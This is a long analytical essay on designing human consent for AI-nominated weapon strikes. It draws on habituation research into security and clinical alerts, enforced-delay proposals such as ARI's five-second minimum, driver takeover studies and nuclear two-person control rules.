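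By default, the system should not release the weapon. No key that operators press routinely, such as "enter", should approve an attack, and a prompt that nobody answers should time out and count as a refusal. Consent should cover only what was on the screen when the operator gave it. If the truck moves off, the software changes the weapon or the video link drops, the system should cancel the consent and ask again, much as the bomb-rack interlock returns to safe when the intent to release ends.

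Refusing should be at least as easy as agreeing, which isn't true of much automation. Olson reports that more than 75 percent of the problems pilots had with overriding their automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Difficulty overriding automation can be fatal. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to continue the landing by pushing against the autopilot, but its design at the time did not let them override it that way. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

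A targeting screen has the equivalent fault if it offers an "approve" button but its "reject" option opens a form. A tired operator with 40 targets waiting will learn that approving is quicker and may start to favour it. One press should be enough to refuse, and the operator can give a reason after the system has made the weapon safe. Accidentally refusing a planned strike usually means only that someone has to review the target again, so the reject button needs little protection. Accidentally refusing to fire at an incoming missile can get the crew killed, so the designer may have to guard both buttons.

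## Keeping confirmation from becoming a habit

The same consent screen can work well on an operator's first day and badly a month later. One reason is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly.

### How attention fades

The first time a prompt appears, the operator has to read it, and the brain stores a rough model of how it looks. When the prompt appears again, the brain automatically compares it with the model. If they match, the operator looks at fewer parts of the screen and fills in the rest from memory. After enough repetitions, the operator may press "approve" before reading the one line that has changed.

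Attention returns if the prompt no longer matches the operator's mental model of it. Attention also recovers during a break, because the model fades, but one night is usually too short for the model to fade completely, and every further repetition of the prompt strengthens it.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) applied this theory to computer security warnings in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. Brain activity and eye movements dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning. The researchers concluded that habituation is automatic and that people who ignore warnings are not being wilfully careless. If so, telling operators to concentrate will do little to prevent habituation.

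### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on a phone

Those measurements came from a five-day experiment that Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) describe more fully in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. The team had already tested 12 ways of varying a warning's appearance and kept the four that held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom as it appeared.

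Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how serious the warnings were. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same, while another 20 appeared as often but looked different each time.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. People rested their eyes on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but eye tracking showed less recovery as the week went on. Changing a warning's appearance didn't stop the decline in the number of points, but slowed it by about a third within a session and about a fifth across the week.

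Rating pictures in a scanner is very different from making a decision, so the team also ran a field experiment. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The team told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

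The results covered 102 students. Those who saw a warning that always looked the same let through 13 percent of the forbidden apps at the start and 45 percent at the end. Among those whose warnings kept changing, the share rose from 13 to 24 percent.

The students' performance fell even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day and more than a third of those warnings listed a forbidden permission.

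Some of the decline may have had causes other than attention. The apps were harmless, so students who broke the rules may have decided that the rules didn't matter. Rejecting an app also meant having to find another one. But the researchers assigned the two kinds of warning at random, so neither explanation easily accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups.

### Making people look at the line that matters

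A designer can also stop people from continuing until they have attended to the important information. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) trained people to click without reading and then measured how many noticed a change. They paid online workers to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a status line counted the dialogs dismissed so far. In most versions, the line changed after two and a half minutes to a notice that workers could press "no" and finish early.

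With a plain dialog, 14 percent of workers noticed the new message and pressed "no" the first time it appeared. Five other designs locked the "yes" button until the worker had done something with the status line or an animation had highlighted or gradually revealed it. With these designs, 43 to 73 percent noticed the message the first time, and the rate was highest when workers had to retype the line. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues say the designs made people two to three times more likely to reach an informed decision, although their percentages work out to three to five times the rate for the plain dialog.

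Printing the line in yellow on black, without locking anything, achieved only 15 percent. The same colours had worked much better in an earlier experiment in which each person saw the dialog once. That dialog offered software from a suspicious publisher called "Miicr0s0ft", and 61 percent of people installed it when the text was plain, compared with 39 percent when it was yellow on black. Showing a prompt to people who have never seen it is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will work after a month of use.

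In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) tested how attention fell with exposure by changing a dialog's message after one, three or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds of them. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third of its starting level as exposure increased. Some of the locking designs also became less effective. Two designs remained effective, and both made people interact with the line that changed, either by retyping it or by swiping the mouse pointer across it from left to right.

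Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated part of this experiment in *Replication*, comparing swiping with the plain dialog. The table gives the share of people who pressed "no" the first time they could.

| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

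In both experiments, people who had to swipe were about two and a half times as likely to notice the message after 20 dialogs as people with the plain dialog. But in the 2019 repeat, the share of people swiping who noticed the message fell by a third between the first dialog and the twentieth, so swiping resisted habituation less well than the original result suggested. Busse and colleagues could not explain the difference, though they suspect the pool of online workers had changed. Both experiments also fit the repetition into a few minutes, so they don't show whether swiping would still work after months of use.

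Swiping becomes fairly quick with practice. In the repeat, the median response time fell from 32 seconds to just under five, compared with two seconds for the plain dialog after the same practice. In the 2014 experiment, retyping stayed slow no matter how often people did it.

### Habits that spread from other prompts

Operators may also pick up the habit from prompts that have nothing to do with weapons. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort web images of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each image, a small notice showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Half the participants saw a security warning after the first image, before any notices. The other half saw it after dismissing 14 notices.

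Two of the warnings looked like the notices. About 25 percent of people accepted the first, a request to share their location, when they had seen no notices, and about 46 percent accepted it after seeing 14. Acceptance of the second, a request to install a browser add-on, rose from about 25 to 39 percent, although that result is only just significant on a one-sided test. Acceptance did not rise like this for two dialogs that looked quite different, one for saving a program and one for opening a spreadsheet with macros. Few people accepted those dialogs, so the experiment could have missed a small rise.

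To check whether people were simply tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to it at about the same speed after 14 notices as after none, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the sorting task or more practised at clicking.

Large software companies encourage developers to make dialogs look alike, because a consistent program is easier to learn. On a targeting console, operators who dismissed similar-looking notices about saved maps and new messages all day would become habituated to the weapon prompt too. A designer who counts only the weapon prompts will underestimate how habituated the operators are.

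### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software displays an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another, and the doctor can usually override it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review of 16 studies, reported an override rate of 90 percent.

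Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, so even a doctor who read every alert carefully would have overridden most of them. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, so the overall override rate is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can still do damage, because overriding becomes a habit and clinicians then miss the alerts that matter.

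In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. An operator who approves 98 percent of nominated targets may be clicking without looking, or 98 percent of the targets may be sound, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the operator is checking. To use the measure that Ray and colleagues recommend, a military has to know which nominations were bad, and one way is to seed the list with test targets it knows should be rejected.

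Some alerts keep their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians overrode 40 percent of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, although the yearly number of alerts rose from 232 to 612. Any one clinician probably sees such a narrow alert rarely. Override rates also differed greatly by setting, with emergency staff overriding 4 percent and family and internal medicine staff 52 percent.

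### From computer warnings to weapons

None of these studies tested weapon operators, so the results apply to them only by analogy. There are good reasons to expect operators to stay more alert than people responding to security warnings. Those warnings interrupt another task and are usually false alarms, whereas answering the release prompt is the operator's job, and the operator knows that a wrong answer can kill people.

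But people also habituate to prompts when answering them is their main task. The online workers only had to answer dialogs, yet 86 percent of those with the plain version missed the new message when it first appeared. Their instructions rewarded speed, but a targeting team in a fast campaign may be under similar pressure.

Higher stakes help, though they may not be enough. In a second experiment, Busse and colleagues let people earn up to 50 cents for accepting properly signed messages and took away the whole bonus if they accepted one from an unknown sender. The money cut the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. But with the plain dialog, starting with 20 routine messages instead of one raised that rate by 16 points, enough to cancel the gain. When people had to swipe, the extra routine messages made almost no difference. The size of these effects won't carry over to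 decisions where lives are at stake, but the experiment shows that people can care about the outcome and still habituate.

Software that nominates many targets recreates the conditions for habituation. The prompt looks the same each time, the right answer is nearly always "approve", and the operator may never learn which strikes were wrong. The US campaign against Iran hit an average of more than 340 targets a day. If fewer than 70 people shared the approvals, they averaged more prompts a day than the students with the app store. Volume seems to matter in hospitals too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10.

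The experiments were also easier than real targeting in one respect, because every bad prompt contained a visible clue, such as a forbidden permission or an unknown sender. In real targeting, a prompt based on an outdated file may contain no such clue.

### Design responses and their limits

The simplest response is to show fewer prompts. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission cut the volume by 75 percent, and staff became more willing to accept the rest. But the 2024 review found high override rates even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. On a targeting console, designers should start by replacing routine confirmations such as "map saved" with a line in the corner of the screen, which doesn't remove the review of any strike.

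Designers can also save the most demanding prompts for the riskiest cases. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that grades its alerts this way. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3 percent of the total and stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54 percent and reminders only 1 percent. Staff probably can't dismiss a mandatory alert as easily as a reminder, which may explain much of the difference. A weapons console could require ordinary consent for every target and add a more demanding step when the imagery is old or homes are nearby.

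Software that reserves the harder confirmation step for riskier targets may grade a target wrongly. If the grade comes from the same database as the target, a school that the database lists as part of a military compound will get the lighter check. Operators may also assume that the software has ruled out any danger when the harder step doesn't appear. Some hospital researchers have proposed software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some alerts accordingly. On a weapons console, similar software could remove the checks that an operator had stopped making properly.

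The field experiment provides good evidence for changing a prompt's appearance, but some of those changes would cause trouble in a weapons system. Red normally signals danger, and operators will stop taking it seriously if it appears at random. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people ignored fewer warnings when the buttons changed places, but an operator under fire who reaches for "reject" and finds "approve" there could release a weapon by accident. It would be safer to vary the border or the order of the facts on the screen and leave the controls where they are.

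The release prompt should also look different from every other dialog, so that operators don't learn to dismiss it by dismissing others. A distinct look won't stop operators from getting used to the prompt if they see it often, as the yellow text showed, so it works best on a prompt that appears rarely.

Requiring people to engage with the field that matters has worked best under heavy repetition. In hospitals, for example, re-entry prevented more wrong-patient orders than a single click did. The designer has to choose a field that would look different if the target were bad. An operator who has to type "launcher" for every launcher will soon type it without looking. If the operator instead has to mark the vehicle on the live image or enter the date of the newest picture, the answer changes from one target to the next. The swiping experiments suggest that this would help, but a designer should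 test it with operators who have already answered hundreds of prompts.

Breaks from warnings reduce habituation somewhat. In the field experiment, a day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next forbidden app, although the estimate is imprecise. Moving operators to another console won't have the same effect if they see the same prompts there.

Software can also record how long each decision takes. In the 2019 repeat, the median response time to the plain dialog fell from nine seconds to two over 20 dialogs. People get faster with practice, so a quick answer doesn't prove carelessness, but an operator who regularly approves targets in less time than it takes to read the screen cannot be reading it.

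## Setting an enforced delay

An enforced delay can stop operators from approving a target before they have had time to read the screen, but they may not spend that time looking at the target. The designer therefore has to decide what operators do during the wait as well as how long it lasts.

### What ends the wait

The simplest design is a fixed wait of, say, five seconds for every target. This is easy to specify and test, but it delays an operator who has watched a truck for 20 minutes as long as one who has just sat down. Operators may also learn to look away until the button lights up.

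The delay can vary with risk, for example five seconds for an isolated radar and a minute for a building near homes. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by a retired US general and a technology executive, argues that safeguards should vary with risk. It proposes the strongest requirements for direct human review where weapons operate in populated areas or select human targets, and more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a bounded area. If the file on a target is outdated, its risk could be graded too low and the delay set too short.

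Finally, the delay can last until the operator completes a task, such as marking the vehicle on the live image. An operator who does this quickly loses little time, but no operator can approve the release without doing it.

H.R. 9729, a bill that three members of the US House introduced in July 2026, also concerns what people check. For five years, it would require forces to verify targets against a second source that did not come exclusively from AI, which might take seconds or hours. Small Wars Journal warns that a final click by an exhausted operator with seconds to respond may become "a ritual", and a short countdown before the click would not obviously change that.

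### A 2.5-second pause in five emergency departments

The most direct evidence on a short enforced delay comes from New York hospitals. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a new prompt in five emergency departments, two for adults, two for children and one for both. The departments together handled 250,000 visits a year, according to The Hospitalist. At the start of every ordering session, the prompt showed the patient's full name, birth date and medical record number. Doctors had to confirm the patient's identity and could not close the prompt for 2.5 seconds.

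NEJM Clinician reports that wrong-patient orders fell 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The drop remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group, so a general improvement across the hospitals probably doesn't explain it. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8 percent below its original level. The prompt seems to have kept most of its effect despite constant repetition, although other changes over those two years could have affected the rate. Like Adelman's trial, the study used the retract-and-reorder measure, which doesn't count errors that nobody notices.

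Doctors looked at the prompt for an average of 4.2 seconds. They averaged 4.9 seconds when they reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds otherwise. The overall average was 1.7 seconds above the enforced minimum, with a standard deviation of 4.0 seconds, so a few long views probably raised the average and most doctors probably clicked soon after the system let them.

Preventing one error took roughly 1,300 prompts, so these few seconds added up to 1.5 hours of physician time. Each doctor spent an average of 2.1 minutes per shift on the prompts. Robert Wears titled his editorial in the same journal issue "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year". The total time would matter much less in planned strikes, which involve far fewer decisions.

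The hospitals introduced the prompt and the delay together, so nobody can tell how much of the 30 percent reduction came from the 2.5-second delay. In Adelman's trial, a single click with no forced wait cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent. The delay may not explain the difference between these results, because the hospitals, the information on the screen and the study designs also differed.

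Re-entering the patient's details may be a better use of the same few seconds. In Adelman's trial, it cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by about 40 percent. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, which reports on a similar check in a different setting, gives the added time in Adelman's trial as 6.6 seconds. In the emergency department, re-entry added 6.2 seconds at first, but staff who knew the system well needed only 4.0. Practised staff could therefore type the details in about the time that Green's doctors spent looking at the prompt.

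### The proposal for a five-second minimum

The most specific proposal for weapons is ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which would have Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement.

Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI's examples are active protection systems on armoured vehicles and systems that shoot down incoming artillery shells and mortar rounds. The minimum delay would mainly cover attacks on people and on "platforms", such as vehicles and ships. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, but they would have to notify Congress. They could also require longer delays, for example where many civilians are nearby.

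ARI also sees a benefit in making human involvement the legal default, because anyone who wants to remove the human then has to justify it. The report acknowledges that, besides time, operators need training, a screen that shows the basis for the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

ARI says its rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which implies that a person must consent before the weapon fires. But a five-second delay would also be compatible with a veto window, in which the weapon fires unless someone stops it. A law should therefore state that the weapon stays locked if nobody responds before the delay ends.

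The requirement should also state what starts the delay. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. ARI describes how a tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. The director either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. A delay that began with the system's first recommendation might already have expired by the time the director gave the order. The director would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if the system had displayed what the order would do, then waited and asked for consent.

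ARI's use of the Tornado case also casts doubt on the five-second figure. ARI argues that the operator, who had less than ten seconds, was in effect a witness to the machine's decision, but a five-second minimum could leave an operator even less time. ARI concedes that the case does not prove five seconds would have prevented the shooting, and presents the figure as the least time in which judgment is possible. A crew that believes it is firing at an incoming missile would probably be exempt from the delay anyway.

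ARI derives the five seconds from two kinds of research. It bases the lower limit on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. As ARI reads them, people need at least about three seconds to build minimal awareness of a situation, and their awareness keeps improving until about seven. ARI takes the upper limit of ten seconds from research on combat identification, citing *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defence report on aids that help soldiers tell friends from enemies.

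The upper limit comes from confusing old data with time to think. According to ARI, identification became significantly less effective when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. A friendly vehicle can move a long way in ten seconds, so a late update may show it in the wrong place. This does not mean that taking ten seconds to think does harm if the display keeps updating. The finding is a reason for designers to keep the display updating throughout the wait.

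### What the driver studies measured

ARI says research on the military problem itself is limited and calls drivers a close civilian analogy. In the main driver study it cites, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic seen from the driver's seat. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed.

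The table combines these results with those from earlier simulator experiments that Lu and colleagues review. The pedestrian result comes from *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, which tested warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds.

| What the driver has to do | Time |
|---|---:|
| Look up from another task | 0.5 seconds on average |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds on average |
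| Check the mirrors | about 3 seconds on average |
| Recall how many cars are nearby | little gain after 7 seconds |
| Detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as someone already driving | at least 8 seconds |
| Recall where the cars are | little gain after 12 seconds |
| Judge which cars are faster or slower | still improving at 20 seconds |
| Regain fully steady control of the car | up to 20 to 40 seconds |

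The time needed depends heavily on the task, and Lu and colleagues did not test five-second clips. Their results also show no sharp lower limit at three seconds. The closest support for one is a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. The shortest time was three seconds, and people generally found 12 seconds sufficient. ARI's seven-second point fits the results for judging the number of cars but not their speeds. For the naval officer in ARI's invented example, whether the boat is approaching or turning away may matter more than the number of boats.

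Other driver research supports ARI's view that a couple of seconds is too short. In one simulator experiment cited by Lu and colleagues, few drivers given two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better.

More time does not always produce better decisions, though. In a later experiment, reported in *Take over!* (2020), Lu, Happee and de Winter showed 32 people similar clips, some with a stationary car blocking the lane ahead. This time, people had to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. Longer clips again improved their memory of the scene. But when there was a hazard, they chose correctly about 75 to 80 percent of the time whether they had watched for three seconds or nine.

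The researchers think this happened because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end of the clip. Extra seconds help if the decisive information is on the screen by then.

People who judged the cars' speeds more accurately tended to make better decisions, although the correlation was moderate and missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. More accurate memory of the cars' number and position was not linked to better decisions. Awareness of speed, which takes the longest to form, may therefore be the most useful for deciding. This is another reason to doubt that five seconds is enough for a moving target.

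None of these experiments imposed a wait on someone who was ready to act. In the clip studies, people watched because they knew questions would follow, so the results show how much an attentive person can take in. They can show that a window is too short, but not that a bored operator will use a longer one. Lu and colleagues say that the 2017 experiment mainly tested perception, since people did not have to work out which cars mattered or do anything about them. An operator has to decide whether a truck is a lawful target, which may require another image or a call to someone who has seen the place.

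Findings about drivers therefore apply only partly to operators. They give good reason to think that someone who has just turned to an unfamiliar, moving scene needs more than two or three seconds. They do not show that five seconds is enough to verify a target, or that an operator who has followed the same truck for 20 minutes needs to wait at all.

The time people need also varies greatly. Claims Journal (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton found drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. According to the article, designers should allow for the full range instead of the average. Designers also can't just ask operators how long they need, because in the 2017 clip study, people who felt short of time did not do significantly worse than others.

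### Whether waiting makes people think

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people reason before they accept a machine's advice. The idea began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 study. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), that study found that forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

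Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of making people think. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI tool produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Combining the two exercises brought no clear advantage and may have made things worse. Yet people rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, so a designer who chose prompts by operators' preference might pick the less effective one.

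A targeting screen could use the same approach by asking the operator what must be true for the software's label to be right. If an old file lists a building as a barracks, one condition is that the building's use has not changed since the last image. Thinking of that condition would give the operator a reason to check the image's date, which a countdown alone does not. However, Ghosh and colleagues tested people reviewing plans for written work, so the benefit may not carry over to targets.

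Neither experiment settles whether doing something is better than waiting for the same time. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this more directly. In the study, 398 people wrote an essay on the four-day working week and then judged eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed, without AI help. For the essay, 99 people had no AI and 98 had a chatbot that would write text from the start.

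Another 107 people started with a chatbot that guided them but didn't write the essay. They got a version that would write text once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A final group of 94 started with the same guidance-only chatbot but got the writing version at times copied from the 107, regardless of what they had written.

| Average result | Writing AI from the start | Unlocked by the person's own work | Unlocked by time |
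|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Essay text copied word for word from AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Flawed passages found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
| Total time on both tasks | 45.5 min | 45.4 min | 47.9 min |

People who unlocked the AI through their own work judged the passages about three minutes faster than those who only waited. They were no better at finding the flaws, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. They rated their effort at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who had the writing AI from the start, but the required work did not lengthen the two tasks overall.

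The timed group also shows that elapsed time is a poor measure of engagement. When the writing AI unlocked for 60 of its members, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. Those with a blank page may still have been thinking, because everyone had source material to read, but a system that unlocks after a set time can't distinguish reading from waiting.

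These groups are hard to compare because Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later, rather than assigning people at random to it and the others. Also, 34 of its 94 members finished without ever getting the writing AI, 14 of them because of a timer fault, which may partly explain why the group copied so little. The waits lasted minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a five-second pause.

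The experiment gives some evidence that requiring an action wastes less time than an equal wait, but no evidence that it catches more errors. The stronger argument for an action is that it can show the operator evidence that a plain wait does not, provided the designer chooses an action that is difficult to complete when the target is bad.

### Choosing the length and the task

No study gives a minimum delay that suits every weapon. A military can find a suitable one by timing trained operators while they do the required check properly on a mix of good and known bad targets. Suppose careful operators take between 6 and 15 seconds to compare the live image with the dated one. A 6-second minimum would prevent operators from confirming a target before they could have finished the comparison. With a 15-second minimum, the fastest careful operators would sit idle for nine seconds on every target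 and might learn to ignore the wait.

Slower operators are safe with the shorter minimum delay as long as nothing forces them to answer when it ends. The screen should therefore not flash or sound an alarm when the "approve" button unlocks, because operators may take that as an instruction to press it.

The countdown should start only when the screen shows the target, the evidence and what the weapon will do, and it should run only while that target is on display. Otherwise an operator could open 40 targets at once, let all the countdowns expire and then approve the targets in quick succession. Any change that cancels the operator's consent should also restart the countdown.

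The designer should combine the minimum delay with one short task that uses the evidence, such as identifying the vehicle in the live image while the software's label is hidden. The delay keeps the operator from rushing the task, and the task gives them a reason to look at the evidence while they wait. The combined exercise in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that adding more questions is not necessarily safer.

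Hiding the software's answer at first makes more sense for planned attacks than for urgent ones. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI helped people think critically when time was short but could hinder them when they had enough time. When a target has just appeared, it may be better to show the operator the answer at once and have them use the few available seconds to check the one fact most likely to prove it wrong.

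## Requiring two people to act

An operator can wait out a delay, type the right details, mark the vehicle and still fire without orders. A mechanism that needs a second person's action can prevent this. Nuclear forces have the most detailed public rules for such mechanisms.

### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

Banks and railways divided access between people long before nuclear weapons existed. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes safes that carried gold from London towards Paris in 1855. Each safe had two locks with different keys, and the railway company kept the keys off the train. Thieves still copied both keys, one from an impression an employee gave them and the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard.

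The earliest nuclear document Pedersen found is a June 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy. It came with a paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on coded locks for nuclear weapons in NATO. Wiesner wanted the locks to guard against "an individual psychotic", unauthorised use by American or allied troops, and seizure by an outside group. A Brookings Institution study traces such locks back to 1958, so the practice is probably older than the memorandum. Some of the locks used split knowledge, in which two people each set half of the code.

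The US Air Force later set out the rule in Air Force Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*. In the 2013 edition, the rule's aim is to prevent an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" by anyone working alone on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Both people must have passed a reliability screening, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Pedersen notes that a 1979 Navy report did not include this last requirement, so a second person who merely watched might have been enough at that time.

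A breach occurs when a person alone has the opportunity to tamper with the weapon. A team member may therefore go out of sight, even to the lavatory, if nobody can reach the weapon from there. A guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. In 2020 the Air Force replaced the instruction with a broader one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*, which keeps these requirements.

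### How a missile crew launches

Two people with keys cannot launch a Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile, on their own. The crew first needs a launch code from outside the launch centre, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) also require two officers to be on duty in the centre, and both must authenticate the order before they send any command to enable or launch a missile. No individual may hold codes that together reveal everything needed to do either.

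The launch switches are also too far apart for one officer to operate both at once. Wellerstein (2018) makes this point about the older Titan II missile in *Two-man rule*.

Even if two officers conspire to launch a missile, crews in other launch centres can monitor it and cancel the launch. At least two centres must normally be able to do this for each missile. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer delays the launch by at least 30 minutes so that the others can notice and cancel it. This is a veto window, meaning that the launch goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Such a window is risky in most weapons, but here it allows a surviving crew to carry out a valid order after an attack has destroyed the other centres.

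Submarines once relied on involving many people in a launch instead of on coded locks. Pedersen relays a 1987 account in which the whole crew heard that a launch order had arrived and two teams of officers verified it. In that account, crew members with no part in the launch sequence held the keys until the officers had verified the order. Submarine crews now also need a code from outside the submarine, according to the Department of Defense's handbook.

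### A genuine order can still be a bad one

The two officers check whether the order is authentic. They do not assess whether it is wise, and the public launch rules do not require them to judge the target. In safety design, the U.S. Air Force treats targeting data from national command channels as valid when it arrives. The weapon system must protect that data from tampering, but this protection would not remove an error that was already in the data.

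In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training. In *NC3 Decision Making*, a paper on nuclear command, Wellerstein (2019) thinks most people would agree that a soldier in a silo should not make that judgement, but asks who should. Some officers might make it anyway. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) report that at least one US submarine captain said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime.

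Two-person control also fails if both people agree to break the rules or if someone forces them to. The Air Force tries to reduce the risk of collusion by screening people and keeping them under review, but screening does much less to prevent coercion. In 1983 robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured flammable liquid over two guards who each knew part of the vault combination. An insider had told the robbers which guards to threaten, and they left with three tons of gold.

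### Always and never

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when a legitimate leader orders its use and never works otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. Requiring a second keyholder makes it harder to use the weapon without a legitimate order, but it also makes a legitimate order more likely to fail, because either person may be dead, asleep, out of contact or unwilling.

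An invented example illustrates the size of the trade-off between preventing unauthorized firing and being able to carry out a valid order. Suppose each officer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being willing to fire without orders and a 1-in-100 chance of being unavailable when a valid order arrives.

| Who must act | Chance that enough officers would fire without orders | Chance that too few can carry out a valid order |
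|---|---:|---:|
| One officer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two officers | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 50 |
| Any two of three officers | about 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring a second officer makes an unauthorised launch far less likely but doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Adding a third officer who can replace either of the others removes most of that increase. These figures hold only if the officers fail independently. If one officer can talk another into firing, or one explosion can kill all three, the real risks are much higher.

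### The president has no second vote

Two-person control requires two people to carry out a launch, but in the United States the president alone has the authority to order one. Wellerstein concludes that the defense secretary mainly advises, and that a determined president could bypass the secretary.

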